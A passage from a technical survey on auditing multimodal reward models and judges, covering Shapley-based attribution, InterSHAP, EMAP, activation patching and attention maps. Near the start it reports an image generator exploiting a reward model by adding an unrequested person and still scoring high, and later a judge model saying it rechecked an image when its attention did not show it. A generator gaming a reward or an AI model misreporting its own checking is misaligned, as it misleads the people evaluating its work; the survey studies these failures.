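Preference training seems to cause part of the trouble. A newer reward model, HPSv3, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 83.4% on Winoground when Su and colleagues asked it whether the picture was a good image of the description. HPSv3 scores 66.9%. Over the same training, its agreement with human preferences between generated images rose from 56.6% to 66.8%. Su and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability to match text to pictures by mixing in pairs with one image and two descriptions, which made up 24%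 of the training data. The resulting model agreed with human preferences 66.3% of the time, about as often as HPSv3.

These reward models' neglect of the text shows in the images they favor. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models give higher scores to attractive faces regardless of the caption. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a case where a generator trained against HPSv3 was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

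Some independence from the prompt is reasonable, just as a judge of answers can reasonably care about clear writing. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) describes the opposite problem in scores that measure only the match between image and text, which mark down good pictures for details that the prompt didn't mention. Ban and colleagues use a human-preference reward to judge general appeal without explicitly checking the prompt, and separate scores to reward the content that the prompt requested and penalize unwanted additions.

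## Dividing a decision between image and text with Shapley values

Accuracy tests miss any effect of the image that doesn't change a verdict. Shapley values divide the margin between image and text, and don't require a label for the pair. However, the results depend heavily on what the auditor substitutes for a missing input and how they add up the values.

### A game with two players

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its cooperating players. For a reward model, the players can be the image and the text. Let v(S) be the margin when the inputs in the set S are real and the rest are replaced with reference inputs.

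The numbers in this example are made up. The reference image is blank, and the reference text is the same answer given twice. A scalar reward model gives identical answers the same score, so with the reference text the margin between the two scores is 0 for any image.

| Image | Answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Identical | 0 |
| Real | Identical | 0 |
| Blank | Real | 1.2 |
| Real | Real | 0.4 |

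A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added, and here there are two. If the text comes first, it adds 1.2 to the margin, and the image then takes away 0.8. If the image comes first, it adds nothing, and the text then adds 0.4. The text's Shapley value is the average of 1.2 and 0.4, or 0.8. The image's is the average of −0.8 and 0, or −0.4. They sum to the actual margin of 0.4. Many studies drop the signs and report shares, which here would be 67% for text and 33% for the image. An accuracy test would not detect the image's effect, because the model makes the same choice with and without the image.

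In symbols, with I for the image and T for the text:

φ_I = ½ [v(I) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(I, T) − v(T)]

If the reference uses identical answers, the first bracket is always 0. The image's Shapley value is then half the image's effect on the margin, so an auditor who has already computed the margin with and without the image learns nothing new from it.

The same is true when v is accuracy. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), accuracy is the usual choice when each modality is one player. If a judge's accuracy is 50% without the real answers, the image's Shapley value is half the Image Reliance Score, and changed verdicts can cancel out in the same way.

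Shapley values become more informative with more players, such as individual words and regions of the image. For n players the formula is:

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first factor is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain, the Shapley value is the only method with all four of these properties:

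- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output with every input real minus the output with none real.
- **Symmetry:** players that contribute equally get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a player that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** the values for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the values for each.

Because Shapley values are linear, an auditor can compute them for each answer's score and subtract one set from the other to get the values for the margin. Any term that depends only on the image cancels.

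### MM-SHAP

MM-SHAP is the best-known way of combining many Shapley values into one share per modality. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) developed it for models that score how well a sentence fits an image, and also applied it to models that answer questions. Each text token (a word or part of a word) and each square patch of the image is a player.

MM-SHAP first cuts the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 16. It then picks a random set of tokens and patches to keep, replaces the other tokens with a mask symbol, blacks out the other patches, and records the model's output. Each token or patch is called a player, and p players can form 2^p sets. A typical caption and its image have about 40 players, which makes more than a trillion sets. MM-SHAP samples only 2p + 1 of them, or 81, and estimates each player's Shapley value from those.

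Finally, it adds up the absolute values within each modality:

text share = Σ|φ_j| over text tokens / Σ|φ_j| over all tokens and patches

The image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to know whether a token matters, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the output. They also avoid using accuracy because it can miss the image's influence. For example, a model that correctly rejects a cat caption for a picture of a dog will probably still reject it when the picture is removed. Accuracy stays the same, even though the model may have used the picture the first time.

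They tested three kinds of early vision-language model on 1,500 photographs, each paired with its own caption and with a random one.

| Model | Text share, own caption (%) | Text share, random caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 |
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| ALBEF, tuned for image retrieval | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, tuned for answering questions | 64.1 | 62.8 |

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that these models differ in which modality they lean toward, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. The share also depends on the input. LXMERT relied mostly on the image when the caption was right and mostly on the text when it was wrong. In question answering, its text share was 51.5%, which suggests balance, but its perceptual scores were 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images.

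In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, LXMERT tended to prefer small numbers when choosing between a caption with the right number of objects and one with a wrong number. Its accuracy was 69.2% when the right numbers were small and 42.6% when the wrong numbers were small, but its text share was nearly the same in both cases, at 47.3% and 46.4%. They present this stability as a strength, because the share measures how much the model uses an input whether or not its answer is right. However, it also means that the share did not reveal a text-only shortcut that produced a 27-point gap in accuracy.

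### Models that generate text, video and audio

When a model writes an answer, each input has a separate Shapley value for each output token. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) scale the Shapley values for each output token so that their absolute values sum to 1. They then average each input's scaled values over the whole output and calculate shares as before.

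On 100 questions about photographs, four models with 7 billion parameters had text shares of 85%, 87%, 89% and 97%. When the models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 points. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the high text shares come from the models or from clues in the questions. The prompt may also raise the text share, because masking the instructions can change the output even if the model uses the image properly. When testing a judge, it would therefore make sense to mask only the two answers and not the grading instructions.

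Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to models that answer multiple-choice questions about music, and masked only the question and the audio. Qwen-Audio answered 47% of questions correctly with an audio share of 21%, while MU-LLaMA answered 32% correctly with an audio share of 47%, so a balanced share did not guarantee good answers. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips, its audio share rose to about 73%. A share measured while a model describes an image may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model judges answers about it.

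A model can also make precise use of an input that has a low share. When Qwen-Audio identified a bell in one recording, the parts of the audio with the largest positive Shapley values for the word "bell" included the moment when the bell rang.

For video, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) treats whole frames and whole words as players, and separates the question from the answer options. It reports both the sum of the absolute Shapley values in each modality and their average per frame or word. FrozenBiLM, an early video model given 10 frames, had a video share of 9% by the first measure and 31% by the second. In models given many more frames, the video could have a large share while each frame had a very small one.

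### Keeping the interaction apart

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps the interaction separate instead of splitting it between the players. For an image and a text it has three terms:

Φ_I = v(I) − v(∅)

Φ_T = v(T) − v(∅)

Φ_IT = v(I, T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

In the worked example, the image alone contributes 0, the text alone contributes 1.2, and the interaction is −0.8. The ordinary Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two modalities, which gives 0.8 for the text and −0.4 for the image. Both sets of numbers add up to 0.4, but the first describes the decision better. The wording favors one answer by 1.2, and seeing the image alongside the answers reduces that margin by two thirds.

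Using absolute values with this split can make opposite effects look the same. Suppose another reward model also has a margin of 1.2 with a blank image, but the real image raises it to 3.6. The Shapley values are 2.4 for text and 1.2 for the image, so the image share is again 33%, even though the image opposes the choice in the first model and adds two thirds of the margin in this one.

InterSHAP, from Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, reports the interaction as a percentage. It builds a table with an entry φ_ij for each pair of modalities and φ_ii for each modality alone:

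φ_ij = sum over all sets S without i and j of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

φ_ii = φ_i − sum of φ_ij over all other j

InterSHAP = sum of |φ_ij| for i ≠ j / sum of all |φ_ij|, including i = j

M is the number of modalities. With two modalities, φ_IT and φ_TI are each half of the interaction, or −0.4 in the worked example. The entries for the modalities alone are 0 and 1.2, so InterSHAP is 0.8/2.0, or 40%. The model whose margin rose to 3.6 has an InterSHAP of 67%, so InterSHAP distinguishes the two models, unlike the ordinary shares.

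For two modalities, InterSHAP matches the Shapley-Taylor shares, but with three they can differ. Suppose the question is "Is the fence red?", and a reward model prefers "yes" to "no" by a margin of 1 only if it has the image, the question and the real answers. If any of them is missing, the margin is 0. Nothing here contributes alone, so the interaction share should be 100%. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 1/3 and each single input 0, as it should. InterSHAP gives each pair a total of 1/2 and each single input −1/6. The sum is still 1, but the interaction share is only 1.5/2.0, or 75%. An auditor who separates the question from the answers should therefore use the Shapley-Taylor index. For a pair of inputs among n, it is:

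Φ_ij = (2/n) × sum over all sets S without i and j of [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from n − 1. The index for a single input is still v(i) − v(∅).

Wenderoth and colleagues define a global InterSHAP, which averages each entry over the dataset before taking its absolute value, and a local one, which takes absolute values for each example first. They recommend the global version for a whole dataset, but it can be badly wrong when applied to margins. Suppose a reward model favors the caption with the correct fence color by a margin of 1, and also favors "red" by 0.1. Half the photographs show red fences and half show blue ones. If the margin is always the red caption's score minus the blue one's, the interaction is +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the rest, so it cancels and the global InterSHAP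 is 0%. If the margin is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, the preference for "red" cancels instead and the global InterSHAP is 100%. The local version gives 91% in both cases, so it is safer for preference pairs, though Wenderoth and colleagues found that errors from masking affect it more.

Other methods measure interactions on a finer scale. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates an interaction for each pair of image patch and word, which could show whether the word "red" interacts with the patch containing the fence. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that weights the sets of inputs differently from Shapley values, and applies it to models that score how similar an image and a text are.

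A large interaction doesn't show that a model uses the image well. InterSHAP was close to 0% when one modality held all the information and 98% when the task required both, but it was also 58% for a network trained on random data. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a rise in InterSHAP from 5.8% to 7.3% on a humor dataset as evidence that its training method encourages complementary use of the modalities. The rise shows more interaction, but a performance test is needed to show whether that interaction is useful.

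### EMAP and partial information decomposition

Empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP) tests whether the interaction improves accuracy. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, run a model on every combination of text and image in a test set, then replace each original output with:

average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − overall average

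The result approximates the model as closely as possible without interaction between image and text. If it is as accurate as the original, the interaction didn't improve accuracy. Removing the interaction lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on a dataset designed to require both modalities, where always giving the most common answer scores 23.4%. On seven other tasks, mostly classifying social media posts, removing it often made little or no difference, even for models that could use it.

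If the test set includes each preference pair in both orders, the average margin for an image over all pairs is 0, because swapping two answers reverses the sign of their margin. EMAP therefore simplifies to each pair's average margin over all the images. Of the two imaginary reward models described earlier, model B had margins of +1 and −1 for the two photographs, which average to 0, so with EMAP it can only guess. Model A had a margin of +1 for both, so EMAP changes nothing. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 500 pairs require 250,000 margins. Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples when a test set is too large.

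Partial information decomposition divides the information two modalities give about a label into redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains these with everyday examples. Redundancy is information in both modalities, such as a smile during an obviously funny joke. Uniqueness is information in only one of them. Synergy is information that appears only when they are combined, such as sarcasm conveyed by a mismatch between words and expression. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) estimates these amounts for datasets and for trained models.

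If the answers in a preference pair are in random order, the image alone gives no information about which is better, so redundancy and the image's uniqueness are both 0. The remaining information is what the text gives by itself plus the synergy, which is what the image adds once the text is known. In POVID, the text alone predicts nearly every label, so there is almost no room for synergy.

### What can distort the numbers

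The choice of reference input can change the result more than any other decision the auditor makes. In the worked example, the margin with a blank image was 1.2. Suppose the auditor instead uses photographs from other pairs, and the average margin is 0.5. The interaction is then −0.1, and its share falls from 40% to 17%, with no change to the reward model or the pair. The blank image may have raised the margin by itself, and an auditor who uses only one reference can't detect this.

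There is no standard reference input to replace the original image or text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which calculates two-player Shapley values for vision-language models, uses the model's padding symbol for both modalities. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates edited images and texts that change the model's prediction. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) uses dataset averages and checks the results against those from zeros and shuffled data. This check is worth copying because a result that holds for several references is less likely to be caused by the choice of reference.

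The text reference can also leak information. Masking every word of two answers leaves their lengths visible, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher may still produce a nonzero margin between them. That margin becomes part of v(∅), so neither modality's Shapley value includes it. Using identical answers as the reference avoids this problem. With a judge, the auditor should still average over both answer orders to remove position bias.

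Masking individual words and patches creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a caption missing half its words beside a photograph with black squares. The model's response to these inputs may tell us little about how it handles ordinary pairs. Treating each modality as one player avoids partly masked inputs, although a real answer with a blank image is still unusual.

The number of players also matters, even when every value is positive. Suppose a reward model prefers "red fence" only when the fence's color is visible, and only the color word and the fence patches affect the margin. If the fence lies in one patch, the word and the patch each get half the credit. If the fence covers three patches and any one is enough, the word gets 75%. If all three are necessary, the word gets 25%. The reward model makes the same grounded choice each time, but its text share ranges from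 25% to 75%. Matching the number of patches to the number of words, as MM-SHAP does, doesn't prevent this.

Taking absolute values also causes a problem when players have opposite effects. If one patch raises the margin by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the image has no net effect, but MM-SHAP counts a contribution of 1. Cutting an image into smaller patches can therefore increase the image's share by separating effects that would have canceled within a larger patch.

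*MultiSHAP* interprets a negative interaction as either conflict or redundancy between the inputs. If the text reference uses identical answers, the image can't produce a margin alone, so it can't duplicate what the text contributes. A negative interaction then means that replacing the reference image with the real one moves the margin toward the answer that the text disfavors.

Sampling adds error to methods with many players. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many samples for their detailed examples, but argue that the errors average out over a dataset. That works for signed values, but errors in absolute values don't cancel. If a patch has no effect and two estimates of its value are 0.1 and −0.1, the signed average is correctly 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.1, so noise can make an unused image appear to contribute. With only two players, sampling is unnecessary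 because four runs of the model give exact values.

A missing input can also receive credit. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested models that predict dementia from six kinds of patient data, hiding up to four kinds and filling the gaps in five ways. The hidden data received between 12% and 23% of the total attribution, and 28% to 45% when all four kinds were missing. A placeholder image might similarly receive credit when a reward model is given a question without a picture.

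Kamalov's results also include a false success. When the training average was both the placeholder for missing data and the attribution method's reference, the missing data got no credit. That zero was guaranteed, because replacing an input with itself can't change the output. With a sample of real patients as the reference, the missing data got 18% of the credit. An auditor who tests a reward model on blank images with a blank reference would get the same misleading zero.

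Finally, the scale of the output can create an interaction. Suppose an image and a text each add 2 to a judge's log-odds of calling an answer correct, starting from 0. Together they add 4, so there is no interaction in log-odds. The probabilities are 50% with neither input, 88% with either one and 98% with both. Each input alone adds 38 percentage points, but the two together add only 48, so the interaction share is 27%. Attributing the margin or the log-odds, rather than a probability, avoids this effect.

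### Applications to reward models

Published applications of Shapley values to reward models appear to cover only text. *SCAR* (2025) uses them to divide a reward model's score among the parts of an answer, so that the model being trained gets feedback on each part instead of one score at the end. The efficiency property of Shapley values guarantees that the parts' shares add up to the original score. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) assigns part of the reward to each token by masking words and recording how the score changes. Both methods are meant to improve training, not to check what the reward model relies on. The methods for images and text come from work on classification, question answering and caption matching, so the text shares of 85% and above found there cannot be used to predict a multimodal reward model's.

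## Tracing the reward inside the network

Computing Shapley values requires only a reward model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the model's weights can also trace the computation inside. In a model with a scalar head, the reward is exactly the sum of contributions from the network's layers, but this sum doesn't separate the image's contribution from the text's. A layer can also add a lot to the reward without affecting which response the model prefers.

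### Splitting the reward into layers

A vision-language model turns both the image and the text into tokens and keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the final hidden state h of the last token is a running total. The reward head multiplies h by one weight vector w and adds a constant b:

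r = w · h + b

r = w · e + Σ (w · attn_ℓ + w · mlp_ℓ) + b, summed over all layers ℓ

Here e is the last token's hidden state before the first layer, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are what the attention and MLP in layer ℓ add to it. Subtracting one answer's terms from the other's splits the margin in the same way. If attention in layer 20 adds 0.3 to the red-fence caption's score and 0.1 to the blue-fence caption's, it contributes 0.2 of the margin of 1.

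Most language models rescale h just before the head. The split stays exact if the auditor applies the same rescaling to every term within an answer. The scale differs between answers, so the auditor has to rescale each answer's terms before subtracting one answer's from the other's.

Some reward models have no single vector w. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video generation, lists three common designs: a small MLP on the last token's hidden state, a score read from special tokens, and the model's score for the word "yes". The formula fails for an MLP head because the head isn't linear. It works for a judge that answers A or B, because the difference between the two letters' scores is h multiplied by the difference between their output weights. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the split covers only the last step, from the reasoning to the letter.

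None of these terms isolates the image's contribution, but an auditor can estimate it better by dividing each attention term by source, since attention's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. The parts from image tokens add up to the image's direct contribution. But an early layer may already have added information from the photograph to the token "fence" about whether the color matches. If the last token then draws that information from "fence", the split counts the comparison as the text's contribution, even though it depended on the image.

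### Attribution compared with patching

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this decomposition to two text-only reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward has an ordinary scalar head, while ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt. The paper tested each model on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a text benchmark.

Applying w to the hidden state after each layer shows where the margin forms. In Skywork-Reward, the margin reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, and in ArmoRM between 64% and 78%, depending on the category. The largest contributions also came late. In both models, the last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories.

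To check whether these components matter, Nadaf used activation patching, which replaces an internal signal with the one from another input and measures how the output changes. In the run on the better answer, Nadaf replaced one component's output with what the same component produced on the worse answer. The change in reward is that component's effect. If attribution identified the important components, the attribution and patching rankings of all 64 components should agree. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

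| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, Skywork-Reward's three largest attributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, all from the last three MLPs. The three largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53 from the first two MLPs and 6.09 from the first attention component. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

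Nadaf says redundancy explains the contrast. Suppose an early component detects that an answer is polite but adds nothing directly to the reward. Two later components read that signal, and each adds 0.5 to the margin. Attribution gives the early component 0 and the later ones 0.5 each. Patching the early component removes the whole margin of 1, because both later components lose their input. Patching one of the later components removes at most 0.5, and less if a component after it compensates.

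Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. Patching it at the last token should change the reward by about as much as its contribution differs between the two answers. A more likely cause is that the library copies signals position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the better answer is longer, its last token, where the head reads the reward, keeps its original signal, so patching the last MLP has no effect.

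The early effects look inflated too. Swapping every signal in the network would change the reward by exactly the pair's margin, and the average helpfulness margin was 6.4. A change of 30 from a single component suggests that the patch garbled the answer by mixing words from two different texts.

The comparison is also small. Nadaf patched only one pair per category, partly because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, against 10 seconds for attribution. For ArmoRM, the attribution used the average of the 19 objectives' weight vectors, so it was only approximate. These results are a good reason to check a large contribution before treating it as a cause, but they don't establish how often the two methods disagree, and the comparison included no images.

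### Patching in another image

Patching should work better with images than with answers of different lengths. Two photographs of the same size normally produce the same number of tokens, and the question and captions stay the same, so every position lines up. For the horse photograph, the procedure would be:

1. Run the reward model on the original photograph with each caption and record the margin, m_red.
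2. Do the same with the edited photograph, record m_blue, and save the image tokens' hidden states after layer ℓ.
3. Run the original photograph again, insert the saved states after layer ℓ, and record the new margin, m_ℓ.

The share of the image's effect that still passes through the image tokens at that depth is:

share_ℓ = (m_red − m_ℓ) / (m_red − m_blue)

Model B, the imaginary reward model that follows the fence's color, has margins of +1 and −1. If patching after layer 10 gives a margin of −0.6, the share is 1.6/2, or 80%. For model A, both margins are +1, so there is no effect to trace and the share is undefined.

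If the image enters only as tokens at the start, the share begins at 100%. It must be 0% after the last layer, since the head reads a text token. Information about the fence moves from the image tokens to the text in the layers where the share falls. Some models feed the image in through separate attention layers, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a different patching interface for each design. Its experiments add random noise to all the image tokens, then restore one component at a time and measure the correct word's score minus the incorrect word's. Because the noise removes everything in the picture, it can't isolate the fence's color the way an edited photograph does.

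No published study appears to have patched images inside a multimodal reward model or judge. The closest is *From Vision to Language* (2026), which alters attention inside two small vision-language models while they score full candidate sentences. On questions about time, scoring whole sentences gave worse results than scoring the labels A and B, so findings from a judge that writes a label may not carry over to a reward model that scores whole answers. Patching is also slow because each layer and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out.

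Results from models that answer questions show which tokens to patch. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 100 pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. At a middle layer, they inserted the hidden states from a picture of the same object in its usual color. The answer switched to the usual color in 60% to 84% of cases. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while patching only the text tokens switched at most 2% of answers to the usual color.

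Patching only the last token, the standard choice for text-only models, switched at most 1% of answers to the usual color and left 90% to 98% unchanged, probably because later layers can still read the original color from the image tokens. An auditor who patched only the last token of a reward model could wrongly conclude that the image has no influence.

### Attention and gradient maps

Attention weights are the easiest internal signal to collect. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) defines a visual attention score as the average attention weight a layer gives to image tokens. In Qwen3-VL, this score stayed low while the model wrote that it was checking the image again, but rose substantially after an instruction from the user. A judge model's statement that it checked the image is therefore weak evidence that it did.

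High attention doesn't show what information the model took from the image. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) tested how well attention could locate a named object and detect its color, material or shape. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the AUROC was 1.00 for location and 0.83 for color. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 0.96 for location and 0.82 for color. Attention could therefore show that a reward model located a fence, but it is a much less reliable guide to whether the model detected that the fence was red.

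Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that text tokens have more than ten times the average gradient of image tokens. This doesn't make the text ten times as influential, because an image may have more tokens. If an image has 500 tokens and the text has 50, an average text gradient ten times as large gives both the same total. An input with a small gradient can also have a large effect, because a model that already assigns near-certainty to the fence's color will barely respond to a slight change in it.

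Researchers usually test such maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, while deletion starts from the full input and removes those parts first. Each test's score is the average probability of the original output across the steps. A good ranking scores high on insertion, because the probability rises quickly, and low on deletion, because it falls quickly.

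Two recent methods did better on these tests than earlier attention and gradient methods. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, which finds the image regions behind a chosen word or sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* presents VTRACE, which ranks image and text tokens together. The experiments used different models and tasks, so scores are comparable only within each experiment.

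| Experiment | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-CAM (gradients) | 0.561 | 0.546 |
| | IGOS++ (gradients) | 0.560 | 0.507 |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| MMStar questions, Qwen3-VL-8B | Attention Rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| | AttnLRP (relevance passed back through layers) | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| | FlashTrace (limited tracing through reasoning) | 0.554 | 0.204 |
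| | VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 |

EAGLE needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the image into about 64 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing the region that most increases this sum:

probability of the words given only the chosen regions + (1 − their probability given only the remaining regions)

Summed over all steps, the first term is the insertion score and the second is 1 minus the deletion score. EAGLE therefore directly optimizes its ranking for these two tests, which partly explains its lead on them. It also led on a more independent test, which checks whether the highest-scoring point falls inside the box people drew around the named object. EAGLE succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 67% for IGOS++. But this test measures agreement with where a person would look, so it doesn't prove that the model used that region. EAGLE took about seven minutes per image,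 while the gradient methods took around a minute or less.

EAGLE also estimates how much a word depends on the image. As it adds regions in order of importance, it sums how far the word's probability rises above its lowest value. This sum, the influence score, is 0 if the probability never changes. A word that becomes less likely as more of the image appears also gets a positive score, so the measure can't distinguish an image that supports a word from one that opposes it. Testing whether the measure can expose a shortcut requires models whose shortcuts are already known.

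VTRACE accounts for the indirect routes that a layer-by-layer split misses. It first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, after subtracting the average for its modality. It then adds up every path from an input token to the output, including those through the model's written reasoning. In one example, a police officer's cap supported the answer through the words "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when only direct contributions were counted, 51st when the strongest path was followed, and 2nd when all paths were added up. Across six benchmarks, leaving out the indirect paths lowered the average insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470.

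The split of credit between image and text comes from a separate calculation, not from the tracing. VTRACE rescales the image tokens' scores so that the ratio of image to text matches a two-player Shapley calculation, which masks each modality and measures how much less likely the response becomes. An auditor who only wants the image's share could skip the tracing and use those Shapley values. The rescaling improved the insertion score slightly, from 0.602 to 0.610, but the insertion and deletion tests favor the rescaling because they also mask inputs and measure the response's likelihood.

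*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the map for a single word can also contain patterns left by earlier words. A judge's map for "red" might highlight the horses because they came up earlier in the sentence. Correcting for this and averaging over several versions of the image raised a score for overlap with the right object from 39.1 to 44.5 for a small Qwen2-VL model. Overlap again tests whether the map is plausible, not what the model relied on.

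### When the network registers the image but doesn't follow it

Low image attribution doesn't show whether a reward model failed to encode the relevant visual detail or encoded it but still chose based on the wording. Studies of vision-language models suggest that they often encode the detail without using it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran a larger set of tests with ten models and 493 pictures. The models favored the color in the picture over the object's usual color 58% to 96% of the time. When they favored the usual color, the picture had still affected the network's hidden states nearly as much. The difference between the hidden states for a blue banana and a yellow one was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large in successes as in failures. Simple classifiers could read the color from an early layer equally well in both cases, with an AUROC above 0.86. The strength of this signal hardly predicted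 whether a model would favor the color in the picture (AUROC 0.53).

The image competed with the models' knowledge that bananas are yellow, not with a written claim. In a reward model, it would usually compete with the wording of an answer, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same thing happens inside the network in that case. The judge in Zou and colleagues' park example behaved as if it does, since it could detect that the image gave no name but still preferred the answer with an invented name. Information that a classifier can read may also be in a form that the model's later layers can't use.

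Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often this kind of failure occurs. They asked two models about the color, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs, and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to detect the object and the correct attribute. The probe found both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated a lower bound:

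1 − (share of errors where the probe finds no evidence) / (the same share after noise partly hides the object)

The bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%, so even by cautious estimates, most errors came from unused evidence. The bounds depend on the assumption that the probe misses evidence in the noisy pictures no more often than it would if the evidence were absent. An intervention gave some support, since increasing attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others.

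Low image attribution is therefore evidence that the image had little effect on the choice, though the model may still have encoded it well. A reward model that encodes the image but doesn't use it is as unreliable as one that can't encode it, but a better image encoder wouldn't fix it. It needs training that makes the wording less useful, such as Li and colleagues' reweighting.

A model may also give the image plenty of weight and still follow the text because the text is more convincing. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a question with an image and a written passage that supported different answers. They blurred the image and scrambled the passage by varying amounts, and modeled the preference for the text's answer as:

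preference = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here e_T and e_V are the evidence from the passage and the image, measured by showing the model each one alone. The weights β_T and β_V show how heavily the model counts each, and π₀ is its preference when it sees neither the passage nor the image. The formula was fitted on cases where at most one input was degraded. When both were degraded, it explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's.

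For Qwen3.5-4B on questions about real-world scenes, the passage supplied 2.88 times as much evidence as the image, but the model gave each unit of text evidence only 0.675 times the weight of a unit of image evidence. The text's total effect was therefore 2.88 × 0.675, or 1.94 times the image's, which is a text share of 66%. This high share came from the larger amount of text evidence, not from a bias toward text. Text evidence would be expected to be stronger here because the passages stated their answers outright, while the models had to interpret the images. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a reward model by blurring the photograph in steps. If the model weighs the image sensibly, the text should gain influence gradually as the image becomes harder to read.

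A model can also appear to trust the text when it actually favors one concept, whichever input that concept comes from (*The Illusion of Grounding*, 2026). Swapping the conflicting answers between the text and the image helps distinguish the two cases. If the model answers "red" both when the text says red and the photograph shows blue, and when the text says blue and the photograph shows red, it is following neither modality consistently.

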